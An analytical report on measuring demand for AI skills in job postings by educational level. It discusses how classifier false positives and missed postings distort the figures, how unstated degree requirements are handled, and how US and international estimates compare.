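- **The false-positive rate** is the percentage of postings that don't ask for AI skills that the software flags anyway.

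Software with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision when few postings ask for AI skills. If 300 of 100,000 postings open to high school graduates ask for them, software with full recall and a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent flags all 300, plus 199 of the others, so its precision is 60 percent. If 4,500 of 100,000 postings for bachelor's graduates ask for AI skills, the same software wrongly flags 191, and its precision is 96 percent.

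The general relation is:

observed share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

In the example, true shares of 0.3 and 4.5 percent appear as about 0.5 and 4.7 percent. The gap in percentage points hardly changes, but the larger share now looks about nine times the smaller one instead of fifteen times. The table shows how other errors would affect the same two groups. All the error rates are invented for illustration.

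| Recall: high school / bachelor's | False-positive rate: high school / bachelor's | Observed shares | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0.2% / 0.2% | 0.50% / 4.69% | 9.4 |
| 80% / 80% | 0.2% / 0.2% | 0.44% / 3.79% | 8.6 |
| 100% / 100% | 0.5% / 0.1% | 0.80% / 4.60% | 5.8 |
| 60% / 90% | 0% / 0% | 0.18% / 4.05% | 22.5 |

Indeed's findings make the third row plausible, with incidental mentions more common in jobs that don't require a degree. The opposite could also happen, because companies that advertise themselves as AI-first may mostly hire graduates. But with full recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 16 times as high among bachelor's postings as among high school postings before the errors exaggerated the ratio between degree levels. False positives therefore usually make that ratio look too small.

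Missed postings can have the opposite effect, as the last row shows. This could happen if employers describe AI use in everyday language when hiring for jobs that don't require a degree, while the AI skill list contains mainly technical terms.

### Estimating the errors

Researchers who know the error rates can calculate the true share by reversing the formula, but when AI postings are rare, small mistakes in those rates change the result a lot. If the false-positive rate in the example were 0.4 percent, the observed shares of 0.5 and 4.7 percent would correspond to true shares of about 0.1 and 4.3 percent, a ratio of 43 instead of 15.

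A random sample is a poor way to measure such a low rate. With a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent, a sample of 1,000 postings would contain about two false positives on average, and about one such sample in seven would contain none. Reading flagged postings from each degree level is more efficient, because multiplying the observed share by the precision gives the share that the software flagged correctly. Reading 200 flagged high school postings would usually estimate the 60 percent precision to within about seven points, which would put the corrected share between roughly 0.27 and 0.33 percent.

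Reading only the flagged postings can't reveal what the software missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example from research on remote work, in which a language model labeled 35,618 LinkedIn postings. The false-positive rate was below 1 percent in every group, and the bias in the estimated pay gap came from remote jobs that the model had missed. The benchmark was also unreliable, since 86 percent of the apparent false positives were remote jobs according to their text.

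False positives distorted the results more in another remote-work study. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024) reports low error rates for a classifier applied to Lightcast postings, but correcting for the classifier's false positives raised the average size of the estimated relationship between remote work and log wages from 0.226 to 0.337.

Remote work in food service is perhaps the closest parallel to AI skills in jobs that don't require a degree, because both are rare. In *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026), a classifier flagged 2.4 percent of 16,315 postings for accommodation and food service jobs in San Diego as remote. In an earlier test on 1,000 postings, its false-positive rate was 0.9 percent. If that rate holds for these jobs, more than a third of the flagged postings are not for remote work.

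Hand labels also contain errors. Meisenbacher and colleagues asked two people to judge 170 cases in which two automated methods disagreed about skills, and the two people agreed only 74.7 percent of the time. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary postings, but the distinction between a requirement and a mention matters most in disputed cases like these.

Some researchers compare postings with outside data instead. *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.72 across occupation groups between the share of postings with generative-AI keywords and the share of surveyed workers who reported using the technology. This suggests that the keywords capture real differences between occupations. The correlation can't rule out the error in the worked example, though, because a false-positive rate that is the same in every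 occupation group wouldn't change it.

### Required, preferred or incidental

Researchers can remove some incidental mentions before they search for skills. In *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, a study of 14 million Chinese postings, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) filter out company descriptions. For a separate analysis of job tasks, Hosseini and Lichtinger remove legal notices and lists of benefits, then use headings such as "Responsibilities" and "Qualifications" to find the relevant passages.

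A language model can also judge each mention in context. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a generative-AI keyword in 603,152 of 198.8 million US postings. They then used a language model to identify jobs that involve building generative AI into a firm's work, which left 131,845 postings, or about 22 percent. The other 78 percent include more than incidental mentions, because the definition also excludes jobs that only involve using ChatGPT and developer jobs at AI laboratories.

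As a check, they looked at how workers describe their jobs on LinkedIn. After ChatGPT's launch, mentions of AI rose by 1.35 percentage points more at firms that had posted such a job than at other firms. This supports their classification of firms, but it doesn't measure precision or recall for individual postings.

Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, tested their classifier on hand-labeled postings. Two people labeled 2,000 postings as related to generative AI or not, and the researchers trained a language model on 1,600 of them and tested it on the other 400. The model classified 97.5 percent of the test postings correctly and had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 87.5 percent. Together these scores imply that it made ten errors and correctly identified 35 generative-AI postings.

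If five of the ten errors were false positives, the false-positive rate was about 1.4 percent. Among ordinary postings, of which perhaps 0.3 percent involve generative AI, a classifier with that rate would label about 1.6 percent as involving it. The false-positive rate among ordinary postings is probably lower, because Cao and colleagues deliberately included 450 postings from fields such as machine learning, where the distinction is harder to make. Still, high accuracy on a sample rich in AI postings is weak evidence that a classifier can measure demand reliably in jobs where AI is rare.

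An F1 score can also mislead. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a classifier for detecting collaboration skills in machine learning postings had a weighted F1 score of 0.91, but it correctly rejected only one of the four postings that didn't call for these skills. The score was high because almost all the postings called for them.

None of these tests separates required AI skills from preferred ones, and no one seems to have published a test of a classifier that sorts AI mentions in postings into required, preferred and incidental. The nearest equivalent is in *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which describes a language model that sorted 474 AI mentions in company annual reports by type, with recall between 0.91 and 0.97 but lower precision. Annual reports have no qualifications section, so these results may not carry over to postings.

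The distinction is difficult partly because one posting can require one skill and only mention another. Hosseini and Lichtinger reproduce an advertisement for a junior product manager that asks for hands-on experience in prompt engineering and "preferably" experience with security products for generative AI. Researchers have to decide whether to label the whole posting or each skill separately.

Commercial estimates of the share of AI postings that require AI skills differ widely. FrogHire.ai's *2026 AI Readiness Report* (2026) puts it at 76 percent for the first quarter of 2026. It also finds AI skills in 19.1 percent of all postings, about four times Indeed's share at the end of February, so its definition of AI skills must be much broader or its pool of postings very different.

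Thunderbit's *AI Fluency Hiring Demand Jumps 24% to 36%* applies simple word rules to a small collection of online hiring comments. In May 2026, 113 comments named a specific AI tool or a term such as "LLM". Of these, 13 had wording such as "required", "must have" or "experience with" nearby, and 11 had wording such as "preferred" or "bonus". This method counts about 12 percent of the AI mentions as requirements. If Thunderbit had treated every AI skill as required unless the employer called it optional, the figure would have been about 90 percent.

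## Reading the educational requirement

As with AI skills, employers require some degrees, prefer others and leave some unmentioned. To calculate the share of postings that ask for AI skills at each degree level, researchers have to assign each posting a single level, and they need a rule for postings that don't mention education.

### From wording to a degree level

The simplest software looks for set phrases. *The Quantum Technology Job Market* (2025), a study of 3,641 postings, first separates internships, then uses pattern matching to label the rest "Bachelor", "Master", "PhD" or "None specified". It has no label for an associate degree, so a technician's posting that asks for one presumably ends up under "None specified". Pattern matching can also mislabel postings, since "MS" may mean a master's degree or Microsoft.

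Lightcast tags every education level a posting mentions in one field and records the minimum in another, according to its *What are the different types of Educational Attainment*. In the first field, "A.A. or B.A. or equivalent" counts as both associate and bachelor's, even if the employer only prefers those degrees. In the second, a posting that requires a bachelor's degree and prefers a postgraduate one counts as bachelor's. Galeano and colleagues used the minimum, which puts each posting in at most one level. With the first field, a single AI posting could raise the AI share of two levels.

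Indeed Hiring Lab found that 10 to 12 percent of US postings list several levels of education, and it classifies these by the lowest. In November 2025, 23.5 percent of US postings on Indeed mentioned a bachelor's degree or higher, but only 19.3 percent required one under this rule. Nearly a fifth of the postings that mentioned such a degree were therefore open to people with less education.

*Upskilling*, a study by Modestino, Shoag and Ballance of US postings around the Great Recession, instead uses the highest level of education each posting names. About 12 percent of its postings named both a bachelor's and a graduate degree. Its main results, which concern changes over time, were similar with the lowest level, but the choice of level matters more for the size of each education group.

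Neither rule handles "degree or equivalent experience" well. Under either rule, the Indiana advertisement for a logistics technician would count as requiring a bachelor's degree, the only degree it names, although an applicant with enough experience could qualify without one.

A degree that is only preferred can cause the same error. In the Burning Glass data that Hershbein and Kahn used, every posting with a preferred level also had a minimum level. Some employers must have stated only a preference, so the software probably recorded that preference as a minimum too. If employers seeking AI skills often state only a preference, some AI postings recorded as requiring a bachelor's degree are open to people without one.

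### None stated and none required

Software gives the same label to job postings that leave out education for opposite reasons. Meisenbacher and colleagues reproduce an advertisement for a barista in Washington, D.C., that requires applicants to be able to lift 40 pounds and understand a computerized till. The employer doesn't mention schooling, most likely because the job requires none. A hospital may leave education out of a posting for a surgeon because everyone knows that surgeons need a medical degree.

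Indeed Hiring Lab found that roughly a third of US postings for physicians and surgeons listed only a bachelor's degree as the minimum. Even a stated requirement can therefore be far below the real one. Employers also ask for licenses that imply schooling. For example, a garage may ask for a mechanic with a particular certificate without mentioning the vocational training needed to get it.

Lightcast's label "Unspecified" probably also covers postings that say "no degree needed", since Lightcast has no separate level for them. It probably includes some postings that do state a requirement, too, since Lightcast acknowledges that its software failed to extract some information.

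Galeano and colleagues cite Christos Makridis and Gil Alterovitz's suggestion that employers leave education out of AI postings because they are reconsidering degree requirements that make AI talent harder to hire. That may be true of some employers. Others may assume that anyone able to do the job will have a degree, and postings from both groups get the same label.

### How often employers state a requirement

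The published figures differ widely, partly because they answer different questions.

| Source | Postings | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galeano and colleagues | US AI postings, Lightcast, 2024 | No education listed | Nearly 25% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | All US postings on Indeed, November 2025 | No education requirement | 51% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | All US postings on Indeed, November 2025 | Bachelor's degree or higher | 19.3% |
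| Indeed Hiring Lab | All UK postings on Indeed, June 2024 | No education requirement | 86.2% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | All UK postings on Indeed, June 2024 | Bachelor's degree or higher | About 4.6% |
| Bone and colleagues | UK postings other than AI and green jobs, Lightcast, 2018 to mid-2024 | Any formal requirement | About 12% |

The last row comes from *Skills or Degree?* (Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany, 2024), which analyzes about 11 million UK postings. Its 12 percent is the share of postings that state an educational requirement, so 88 percent state none. The Atlanta Fed's 25 percent is the US share that state none, but it covers only AI postings. Indeed's 19.3 percent leaves out postings that ask for a high school diploma or an associate degree; the share with any requirement was about 49 percent.

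When the same qualifications are counted, Lightcast's UK postings appear to state educational requirements considerably more often than Indeed's, although the two sources' overall shares look similar. Indeed Hiring Lab's figures imply that about 14 percent of postings state a requirement, but that share includes school exams and vocational qualifications. The levels that Bone and colleagues analyze in the Lightcast data apparently begin at the HNC and HND, technical qualifications just below a bachelor's degree.

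Much of the difference between US and UK degree requirements comes from how often employers mention education at all. In January 2024, 17.8 percent of US postings on Indeed required at least a bachelor's degree, after adjustment for the mix of job titles, nearly four times the UK share. But 48 percent of US postings stated some educational requirement, compared with 13.8 percent in the UK. Among postings that stated one, 37 percent in the US and 33 percent in the UK asked for a bachelor's degree or higher. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that British employers may feel less need to mention degrees because so many applicants have one, or that leaving them out may be customary.

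### Where to put the unstated postings

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 job postings, half don't state an education level, and neither do a quarter of the postings that ask for AI skills. At each of the three stated levels, the share of postings that ask for AI skills is close to the Atlanta Fed's figure.

| Stated level | All postings | AI postings | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 24,000 | 120 | 0.50% |
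| Associate | 5,000 | 70 | 1.40% |
| Bachelor's or higher | 21,000 | 1,010 | 4.81% |
| None stated | 50,000 | 400 | 0.80% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,600 | 1.60% |

A researcher could leave out the 50,000 unstated postings or assign them to education levels. Treating them all as open to high school graduates raises the AI share at that level from 0.50 to 0.70 percent (520 ÷ 74,000) and leaves the shares at the other two levels unchanged.

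The researcher could also divide the postings with no stated requirement among the levels in proportion to the postings that state one, of which 48 percent are at the high school level, 10 percent at the associate level and 42 percent at the bachelor's level or higher. If the 400 AI postings among them follow the same split, the AI share of the top level falls from 4.81 to 2.80 percent, because only 168 of the 21,000 postings added to it are AI postings. Dividing the 400 in proportion to the AI postings that state a requirement, most of which require a bachelor's degree or higher, is probably more realistic. All three AI shares then fall by a third.

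| Treatment of unstated postings | High school | Associate | Bachelor's or higher | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.50% | 1.40% | 4.81% | 9.6 |
| All to high school | 0.70% | 1.40% | 4.81% | 6.8 |
| All in proportion to stated postings | 0.65% | 1.10% | 2.80% | 4.3 |
| AI and other postings each in proportion to their own stated levels | 0.33% | 0.93% | 3.21% | 9.6 |
| AI postings in proportion to stated AI postings; others to high school | 0.22% | 1.86% | 6.31% | 29.0 |

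The last row assumes that most postings with no stated requirement are for jobs that need little schooling, but that most of the AI postings among them are for jobs that need a degree. Both assumptions are plausible. Graduate postings are then 29 times as likely to ask for AI skills as high school postings, compared with about four times in the third row. The order of the education levels is the same in every row, so the finding that AI skills are more common in graduate jobs doesn't depend on these assumptions, but the size of the gap does.

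### Requirements rise when applicants are plentiful

Employers also ask for degrees more often when more people are looking for work. Modestino and colleagues studied 74 middle-skill occupations, such as administrative assistants and construction managers, in 2007, 2010 and 2012. When the local unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, it increased the share of postings asking for a bachelor's degree by about half a percentage point.

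High unemployment and stricter requirements could have a common cause, such as new technology. *Upskilling* therefore looks at veterans returning from Iraq and Afghanistan, whose arrival didn't depend on local business conditions. Requirements rose for logisticians, many of whom are veterans, but not for occupational therapy assistants, few of whom are. The published version (2020) also finds the link between available workers and stricter requirements when it compares postings for the same job title at the same firm.

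Their follow-up, *Downskilling* (2016), sets out a model of why employers do this. An employer can hire a less-skilled applicant now or keep the job open in the hope of finding a more skilled one. If skilled applicants are spread randomly over vacancies, the chance that a vacancy attracts at least one is:

chance = 1 − e^(−s)

Here s is the average number of skilled applicants per vacancy. When s is 0.5, a vacancy has a 39 percent chance of getting at least one skilled applicant, and when s is 2, the chance is 86 percent. When skilled workers are plentiful, more employers find it worth waiting for one, so they ask for a degree.

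The same reasoning implies that employers relax their requirements in a recovery. Modestino and colleagues analyzed 82.5 million postings and found that each one-percentage-point fall in local unemployment between 2010 and 2014 reduced the share requiring a bachelor's degree by about 0.27 percentage points. Requirements also fell in farming and manufacturing near new shale gas fields, where the gas industry was drawing workers away.

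Hershbein and Kahn dispute how much of the increase was temporary. By 2010, employers in metropolitan areas hit hard by the recession had raised the share of postings with any education requirement by 5.4 percentage points more than employers in areas hit lightly. In 2015 the difference was still 4.1 percentage points, although local labor markets had largely recovered. They conclude that firms had reorganized around machines and more-skilled workers. They also criticize the research on the recovery for leaving out about 35 percent of the available postings and giving small counties the same weight as large ones.

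The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Modestino and colleagues estimate that the recovery reversed at most about 20 percent of the total increase in requirements, so much of the increase may have lasted. Hershbein and Kahn found that the increase faded in some low-skilled occupations.

Evidence on whether employers relaxed degree requirements during the pandemic is mixed. The Conference Board's *Employers Lowering Education Qualifications* (2021) reports that labor shortages led companies to ask for bachelor's degrees less often in occupations that don't usually need one. Bone and colleagues cite research that found the share of postings for intensive-care nurses requiring a bachelor's degree fell from 35 to 23 percent between 2019 and 2020. But degree requirements rose across all US postings on Indeed between summer 2020 and early 2022, even as workers became scarcer. Indeed Hiring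 Lab suggests that employers were trying to replace experienced, educated staff who had quit or retired.

### What has happened since 2023

The share of US postings on Indeed that require at least a bachelor's degree rose from 16.6 percent in November 2023 to 19.3 percent in November 2025. Most of this increase seems to reflect a change in the mix of jobs posted. When Indeed Hiring Lab held the mix of job titles at its 2019 proportions, the 12-month average share rose only from 18.5 percent in March 2024 to 18.6 percent in November 2025.

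The lab nevertheless attributes a substantial part of the overall rise to stricter requirements within occupations, because the share rose while most white-collar postings were falling. But the share could also have risen because other postings fell faster. The adjusted series is also imperfect, because it gives little weight to job titles that were rare in 2019, which probably include many AI jobs.

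The decline is longer in Lightcast's data. Hatton and Milde, in *Degree Requirements are Dropping*, found that degree requirements had fallen by roughly 14 percent since 2019 in US jobs that traditionally required a college degree. But they found an increase in information technology and computer science, whereas Indeed found that requirements in software development fell by 8.4 percentage points between January 2019 and January 2024. *Are Bachelor’s Degrees Losing Their Importance in Recruiting?*, by BHEF, a US network of companies and universities, also reports a long-term increase in IT, but says degree requirements for production managers fell from 39 percent in 2010 to 28 percent in 2025. The disagreement over technology jobs complicates research on AI skills, since so many AI postings are for these jobs.

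### How this affects the trend in AI share

When employers change their degree requirements, postings move from one educational level to another, and the share of postings at each level that list AI skills can change even if demand for those skills doesn't. Suppose a shortage of workers leads employers to accept an associate degree for 1,000 jobs that used to require a bachelor's, and the postings for 30 of those jobs list AI skills.

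| Level | AI share before | AI share after |
|---|---|---|
| Associate | 70 ÷ 5,000 = 1.40% | 100 ÷ 6,000 = 1.67% |
| Bachelor's or higher | 1,010 ÷ 21,000 = 4.81% | 980 ÷ 20,000 = 4.90% |

Both AI shares rise, although no employer has added or dropped an AI skill. They rise because the 1,000 jobs have an AI share of 3 percent, which is below the average for the level they left and above the average for the level they joined. In a recession, the same jobs would move back and both shares would fall. If employers deleted the bachelor's requirement without naming a lower degree, only the bachelor's share would change.

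The 1,000 jobs in the example are 1 percent of all postings, about the size of the change between 2010 and 2014. County unemployment fell by an average of 3.3 points over that period, and at 0.27 points for each point of unemployment, that comes to 0.9 percent of postings. The Atlanta Fed's series begins in 2010, when unemployment was high, so relaxed requirements may have contributed a little to its long-run increases. They are unlikely to explain the 0.6-point rise in the AI share of associate-degree postings in 2024 alone. US unemployment rose slightly that year, which should have pushed the share down.

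A change in the share of postings that state any educational requirement can have a larger effect. In Hershbein and Kahn's data, that share rose from 34 percent in 2007 to 57 percent in 2010–2015. Postings that asked for a bachelor's degree rose from 17 to 27 percent of all postings, but fell from 50 to 47 percent of those that stated a requirement. Postings that asked for a high school diploma rose from 9 to 20 percent of all postings, so the share of them asking for AI skills would describe a very different set of jobs in each period.

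Researchers can keep the groups stable by classifying postings by occupation instead, using the typical entry-level education that the Bureau of Labor Statistics assigns to each one. This method also puts a surgeon's posting at the right level when the hospital doesn't mention a degree. But it assigns a single level to occupations that people enter by several routes. Lightcast gives an example in which 66 percent of registered nurse jobs call for an associate degree and 23 percent for a bachelor's, so either level would misclassify many postings.

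## AI demand at each degree level in the United States

Galeano and colleagues sorted US job postings from 2010 to 2024 by the education that employers stated, partly to help two-year colleges decide what to teach. This method has drawbacks, but it shows roughly what job seekers with a given degree would find.

There were reasons to expect demand for AI skills to grow both above and below the bachelor's level. About half of workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) have no bachelor's degree, but only 26 percent of them are in science and engineering occupations, compared with 90 percent of STEM workers who have one. Forecasters also expected generative AI to affect mainly professional office jobs. But demand could also grow below the bachelor's level, because the share of all workers without a bachelor's degree who were in science and engineering occupations rose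 from 1.6 percent in 2011 to 2.3 percent in 2021, and companies had begun to use generative AI in sales, service and human resources.

### A large step at the bachelor's degree

For the study's five levels of minimum education, the AI shares in 2024 were:

| Minimum education stated | AI share | Difference from the level below | Ratio to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or equivalent | 0.5% | – | – |
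| Associate degree | 1.4% | 0.9 points | 2.8 |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.7% | 3.3 points | 3.4 |
| Master's degree | 5.0% | 0.3 points | 1.1 |
| Doctoral or professional degree | 5.3% | 0.3 points | 1.1 |

Employers were about nine times as likely to ask for AI skills in a posting for bachelor's graduates as in one for high school graduates. The share of postings that asked for these skills hardly changed above the bachelor's level.

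The leveling off of the AI share at the highest degree level is surprising, since many AI researchers have doctorates. It may be partly because the study groups research doctorates with professional degrees, so the highest level includes doctors and lawyers as well as machine learning scientists. If half the postings at that level were for medical and legal jobs with an AI share of 0.5 percent, the other half would need an AI share of about 10 percent to produce the average of 5.3 percent.

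Grouping postings by the minimum degree required also narrows the differences between levels, because a machine learning posting that prefers a doctorate but accepts a bachelor's degree raises the AI share at the bachelor's level. The small gaps between the highest degree levels are therefore weak evidence about whether a graduate degree helps someone get an AI job.

Galeano and colleagues often write "occupations" when they mean postings, which can be misread. Two postings for web developers fall into different levels if one asks for an associate degree and the other for a bachelor's, even though the occupation is the same. "Occupations that require at least an associate degree" are postings with an associate degree as the minimum. The group excludes postings that require a bachelor's degree or more. Including them would have raised the group's AI share well above 1.4 percent.

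The study's percentages are the share of postings at each degree level that require an AI skill. In a summary for SSTI, a US nonprofit that promotes technology-based economic development, Hujber mistakenly reverses them, writing that among postings requiring an AI skill, 5.3 percent required a doctoral or professional degree, 5.0 percent a master's and 4.7 percent a bachelor's. The study's five percentages add up to only 16.9, so this reading would leave 83 percent of AI postings with no stated education requirement, whereas Galeano and colleagues found that nearly 25 percent had none.

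### Growth in points and in proportion

The AI share of associate-degree postings rose from 0.4 percent in 2010 to 0.8 percent in 2023, then jumped to 1.4 percent in 2024.

| Postings | 2010 | 2023 | 2024 | Rise, 2010–2024 | Proportional rise, 2010–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate degree | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.0 points | 250% |
| All postings | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.2 points | 240% |

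AI demand at the associate level seems to have grown proportionally slightly faster than the total, but rounding alone could explain the difference. A published 0.4 percent could be anything from 0.35 to 0.45 percent, so the true rise at the associate level was between about 200 and 314 percent.

Proportional growth and percentage-point growth can give very different impressions when the starting points differ. If the AI share of bachelor's postings had also risen by 250 percent to reach 4.7 percent, it would have started at about 1.3 percent and gained 3.4 points. That would mean 34 more AI postings in every 1,000 for bachelor's graduates, compared with 10 more for people with associate degrees. Equal proportional growth would therefore have widened the gap between the two groups. The study reports considerable growth at the bachelor's level and above but gives no 2010 figures for those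 levels.

The timing of growth at the associate level is more distinctive, because 0.6 points of the 1.0-point rise came in 2024 alone. Most of the overall rise since 2010 came before ChatGPT existed. The overall AI share was 0.8 percent in 2016, 1.4 percent in 2018 and 1.5 percent in 2019. Galeano and colleagues describe this share as rising steadily until 2023, but their annual figures show that it fell in 2013 and 2020 as well as in 2023.

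A one-year increase is weak evidence of a new trend, especially in what may be a small group. Galeano and colleagues don't report how many postings are at each level. If 5 percent of the roughly 37 million postings in 2024 had an associate degree as their minimum, the increase of 0.6 points would amount to about 11,000 postings. A few large employers could produce a change of that size by rewriting their standard job descriptions. Most of the growth below the bachelor's level was in computer and mathematical jobs, which makes it less likely that employers were adding AI skills to postings for all kinds of jobs.

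In 2024, 14 of every 1,000 associate-degree postings listed an AI skill. The study's conclusion that people trained at two-year and technical colleges are competing for jobs in which employers expect AI skills is therefore true of only some jobs. These applicants may also be competing with people who have more education than the posting asks for. Indeed Hiring Lab cites research showing that employers typically hire people with college degrees even for roles without a formal education requirement, and employers could do the same where the stated minimum is an associate degree.

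### The 8.6 percent growth rate

Galeano and colleagues also give an annual growth rate of 8.6 percent for 2010 to 2024, which they use to separate fast-growing from slow-growing occupation groups. They describe it in the main text as the growth rate of AI postings, but in the note to their chart as the growth rate of the share of postings that ask for AI skills. The two rates differ whenever the total number of postings changes.

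The second description is almost certainly correct. If the number of AI postings had grown by 8.6 percent a year to reach 628,000 in 2024, there would have been about 198,000 in 2010. AI postings made up about 0.5 percent of all postings that year, so the total would have been between 36 and 44 million. But the dataset averages only 28.5 million postings a year, and 2010 is very unlikely to have been one of its biggest years.

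Even as a growth rate of the share, 8.6 percent doesn't quite match the 240 percent increase that the study reports. The annual rate *g* follows from:

(1 + g)^14 = share in 2024 ÷ share in 2010

With shares of 1.7 and 0.5 percent, the annual growth rate *g* is about 9.1 percent. Growth of 8.6 percent a year for 14 years would increase the share by about 217 percent. Rounding can explain the difference, since unrounded shares that round to the published values would give anything from 8.2 to 10.2 percent a year. The 240 percent was apparently calculated from the rounded shares, so it is less reliable than the 8.6 percent.

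By the same formula, the AI share of associate-degree postings grew about 9.4 percent a year, with a range of 8.2 to 10.7 percent, which isn't distinguishable from the national rate.

### Similar skill names, unknown depth

Galeano and colleagues combined the five levels into two groups, below a bachelor's degree and bachelor's or above, and listed the ten AI skills employers requested most in each. Six skills appeared on both lists, which the researchers call notably similar.

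Six shared skills should leave four exceptions for each group, but a note to the study lists only three. Either the note omits one per group or the lists share seven skills. At or above the bachelor's level, the listed exceptions are natural language processing and two toolkits for building neural networks, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Below it, they are knowledge-based systems, Data Version Control (software for tracking changes to datasets and models) and OpenAI Gym environments, which researchers use to train systems by trial and error.

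It would be odd for employers to want OpenAI Gym mainly in jobs that don't require a bachelor's degree, so false matches may explain the result. Fitness clubs advertise for people to work in a "gym environment", and "DVC", the usual abbreviation for Data Version Control, also stands for Disney Vacation Club. The study doesn't discuss this possibility, and Lightcast's software is supposed to use context to avoid such errors. But AI postings are so rare at these levels that a few errors could put a skill in the top ten.

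Even with perfect matching, a list of skill names can't show how much an employer expects. "Machine learning" might mean designing a model in one posting and checking its output in another. The ranking also doesn't show how often each skill appears. Two groups of postings could have the same top ten skills even if every skill on the list appeared eight times as often in one group. Galeano and colleagues leave open whether jobs for bachelor's graduates need a broader set of AI skills or deeper knowledge of them.

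For *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* (2025), the think tanks interface and CEPS searched 71.6 million European vacancies from May 2023 to April 2024 for 251 AI skills, which they sorted by depth into three tiers. The lowest tier includes prompt engineering and general AI literacy, the middle tier includes basic machine learning, and the highest includes deep learning. About a third of the AI vacancies fell into the lowest tier, almost half into the middle and about a fifth into the highest.

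Researchers could apply Interface's method to each degree level in the US data, though Interface doesn't split these results by education. This would show whether employers ask high school graduates mostly for AI literacy and bachelor's graduates for engineering skills. The method would still count every mention of a given skill as equally demanding, and a posting wrongly matched to OpenAI Gym would probably count as demand for advanced expertise.

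### Public and private employers

In a supplementary analysis of 2024 postings, Galeano and colleagues found that nearly 19 percent of public-sector AI postings listed a high school diploma or an associate degree, compared with 9 percent in the private sector. Nearly a quarter of AI postings in both sectors listed no education requirement, so about 56 percent of public-sector and 66 percent of private-sector AI postings were at the bachelor's level or above. Makridis and Alterovitz had found a similar difference between the sectors in postings from 2017 to 2023, for both technical and non-technical AI jobs.

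The gap between 19 and 9 percent could come entirely from the kinds of jobs each sector advertises, because both figures are shares of AI postings. They don't show that public employers are more likely than private ones to ask for AI skills when hiring people without a bachelor's degree. Suppose both sectors asked for AI skills in 0.7 percent of postings below the bachelor's level and 4.8 percent of those at or above it. The gap would still appear if, among postings with a stated requirement, about 70 percent of public ones and 48 percent of private ones were below the bachelor's level.

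The study doesn't report the mix of jobs, and the little evidence available is indirect. On Indeed, 43.7 percent of postings in Washington, D.C., required at least a bachelor's degree in November 2025, the highest share in the country. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes this to the concentration of federal, policy, legal and professional jobs there. If public employers elsewhere also ask for degrees more often than private ones, the mix of jobs can't explain the contrast, and public employers would be more open to AI workers without a bachelor's degree. But Washington isn't typical of the public sector, which also employs people such as bus drivers and school cooks.

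### Newer US figures

No one appears to have published an update of the five AI shares for 2025 or 2026. Lightcast's analysis of 2025 postings, by Hatton and Milde, instead compares how often AI postings and other postings require a degree.

The 2024 figures are surely too low today because the overall AI share has risen so much. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) shows AI skills in nearly 3.5 percent of US vacancies by the end of 2025, somewhat more than the Atlanta Fed's later figure of about 3 percent. If every level had grown at the same rate as the Atlanta Fed's overall share, the AI share would now be about 0.9 percent for high school postings, 2.5 percent for associate-degree postings and 8.3 percent for bachelor's postings. But growth differs by level. In 2024, the AI share rose by about 75 percent at the associate level and by 31 percent overall.

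### Evidence from other countries

International studies usually sort AI postings by occupation. The OECD's *Demand for AI skills in jobs* reports that many AI postings are for "professionals" or "technicians and associated professionals", groups in which most jobs need a degree or other advanced training. This fits the US pattern, but only loosely, because people in the same occupation have different levels of education.

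The totals aren't directly comparable either. The OECD's *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* found AI skills in less than 1 percent of postings. According to VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research, the underlying study counted a posting only if it listed at least two generic AI skills or one specific one. The Atlanta Fed required only one AI skill of either type. The stricter rule probably excludes more postings for people who use AI than for those who build it, so it would tend to make AI demand look more concentrated in jobs that require graduate degrees.

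A chapter by Lightcast staff in Pouliakas and Santangelo's *Human-centred digital transitions and skill mismatches in European workplaces* (2026), published by Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, groups occupations by how often their postings ask for AI skills. The shares range from 73 percent for data scientists to 0.5 percent for logistics engineers, but the chapter doesn't break them down by education. Its overall figure of 0.087 percent for the first half of 2024 is about a tenth of what interface's European count implies, although both use Lightcast data. The figure probably counts only jobs with AI in the title, because the chart behind it covers "AI titles". The chapter also gives 0.13 percent for generative AI alone, which would be impossible if 0.087 percent covered every posting with an AI skill.

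Where a study gives only the degree share of AI postings, researchers can still work out the AI share of a degree level if they also know how common that degree is among all postings:

AI share of a level = overall AI share × (degree share of AI postings ÷ degree share of all postings)

In the United Kingdom, Bone and colleagues found that nearly 33 percent of AI postings stated a formal educational requirement, compared with about 12 percent of ordinary postings. Postings with a stated requirement were therefore about 3.6 times as likely to ask for AI skills as those without one. AI postings also asked for master's degrees and doctorates more often. But few British employers mention education, so this comparison describes an unusual minority of jobs.

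The Chinese evidence suggests that AI demand rises again at the graduate level. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, analyzed 6.8 million Chinese postings. In a group made up mostly of computer and mathematical jobs, 10 percent of postings contained an AI keyword. Employers required graduate degrees in 17 percent of the postings with a keyword and 4 percent of the whole group. By the formula above, about 43 percent of the postings that required a graduate degree contained an AI keyword, compared with about 9 percent of the rest. CSET's better-known figure, that 53 percent of technical AI postings require a bachelor's degree, covers a much broader group, defined by occupation whether or not the posting mentioned AI.

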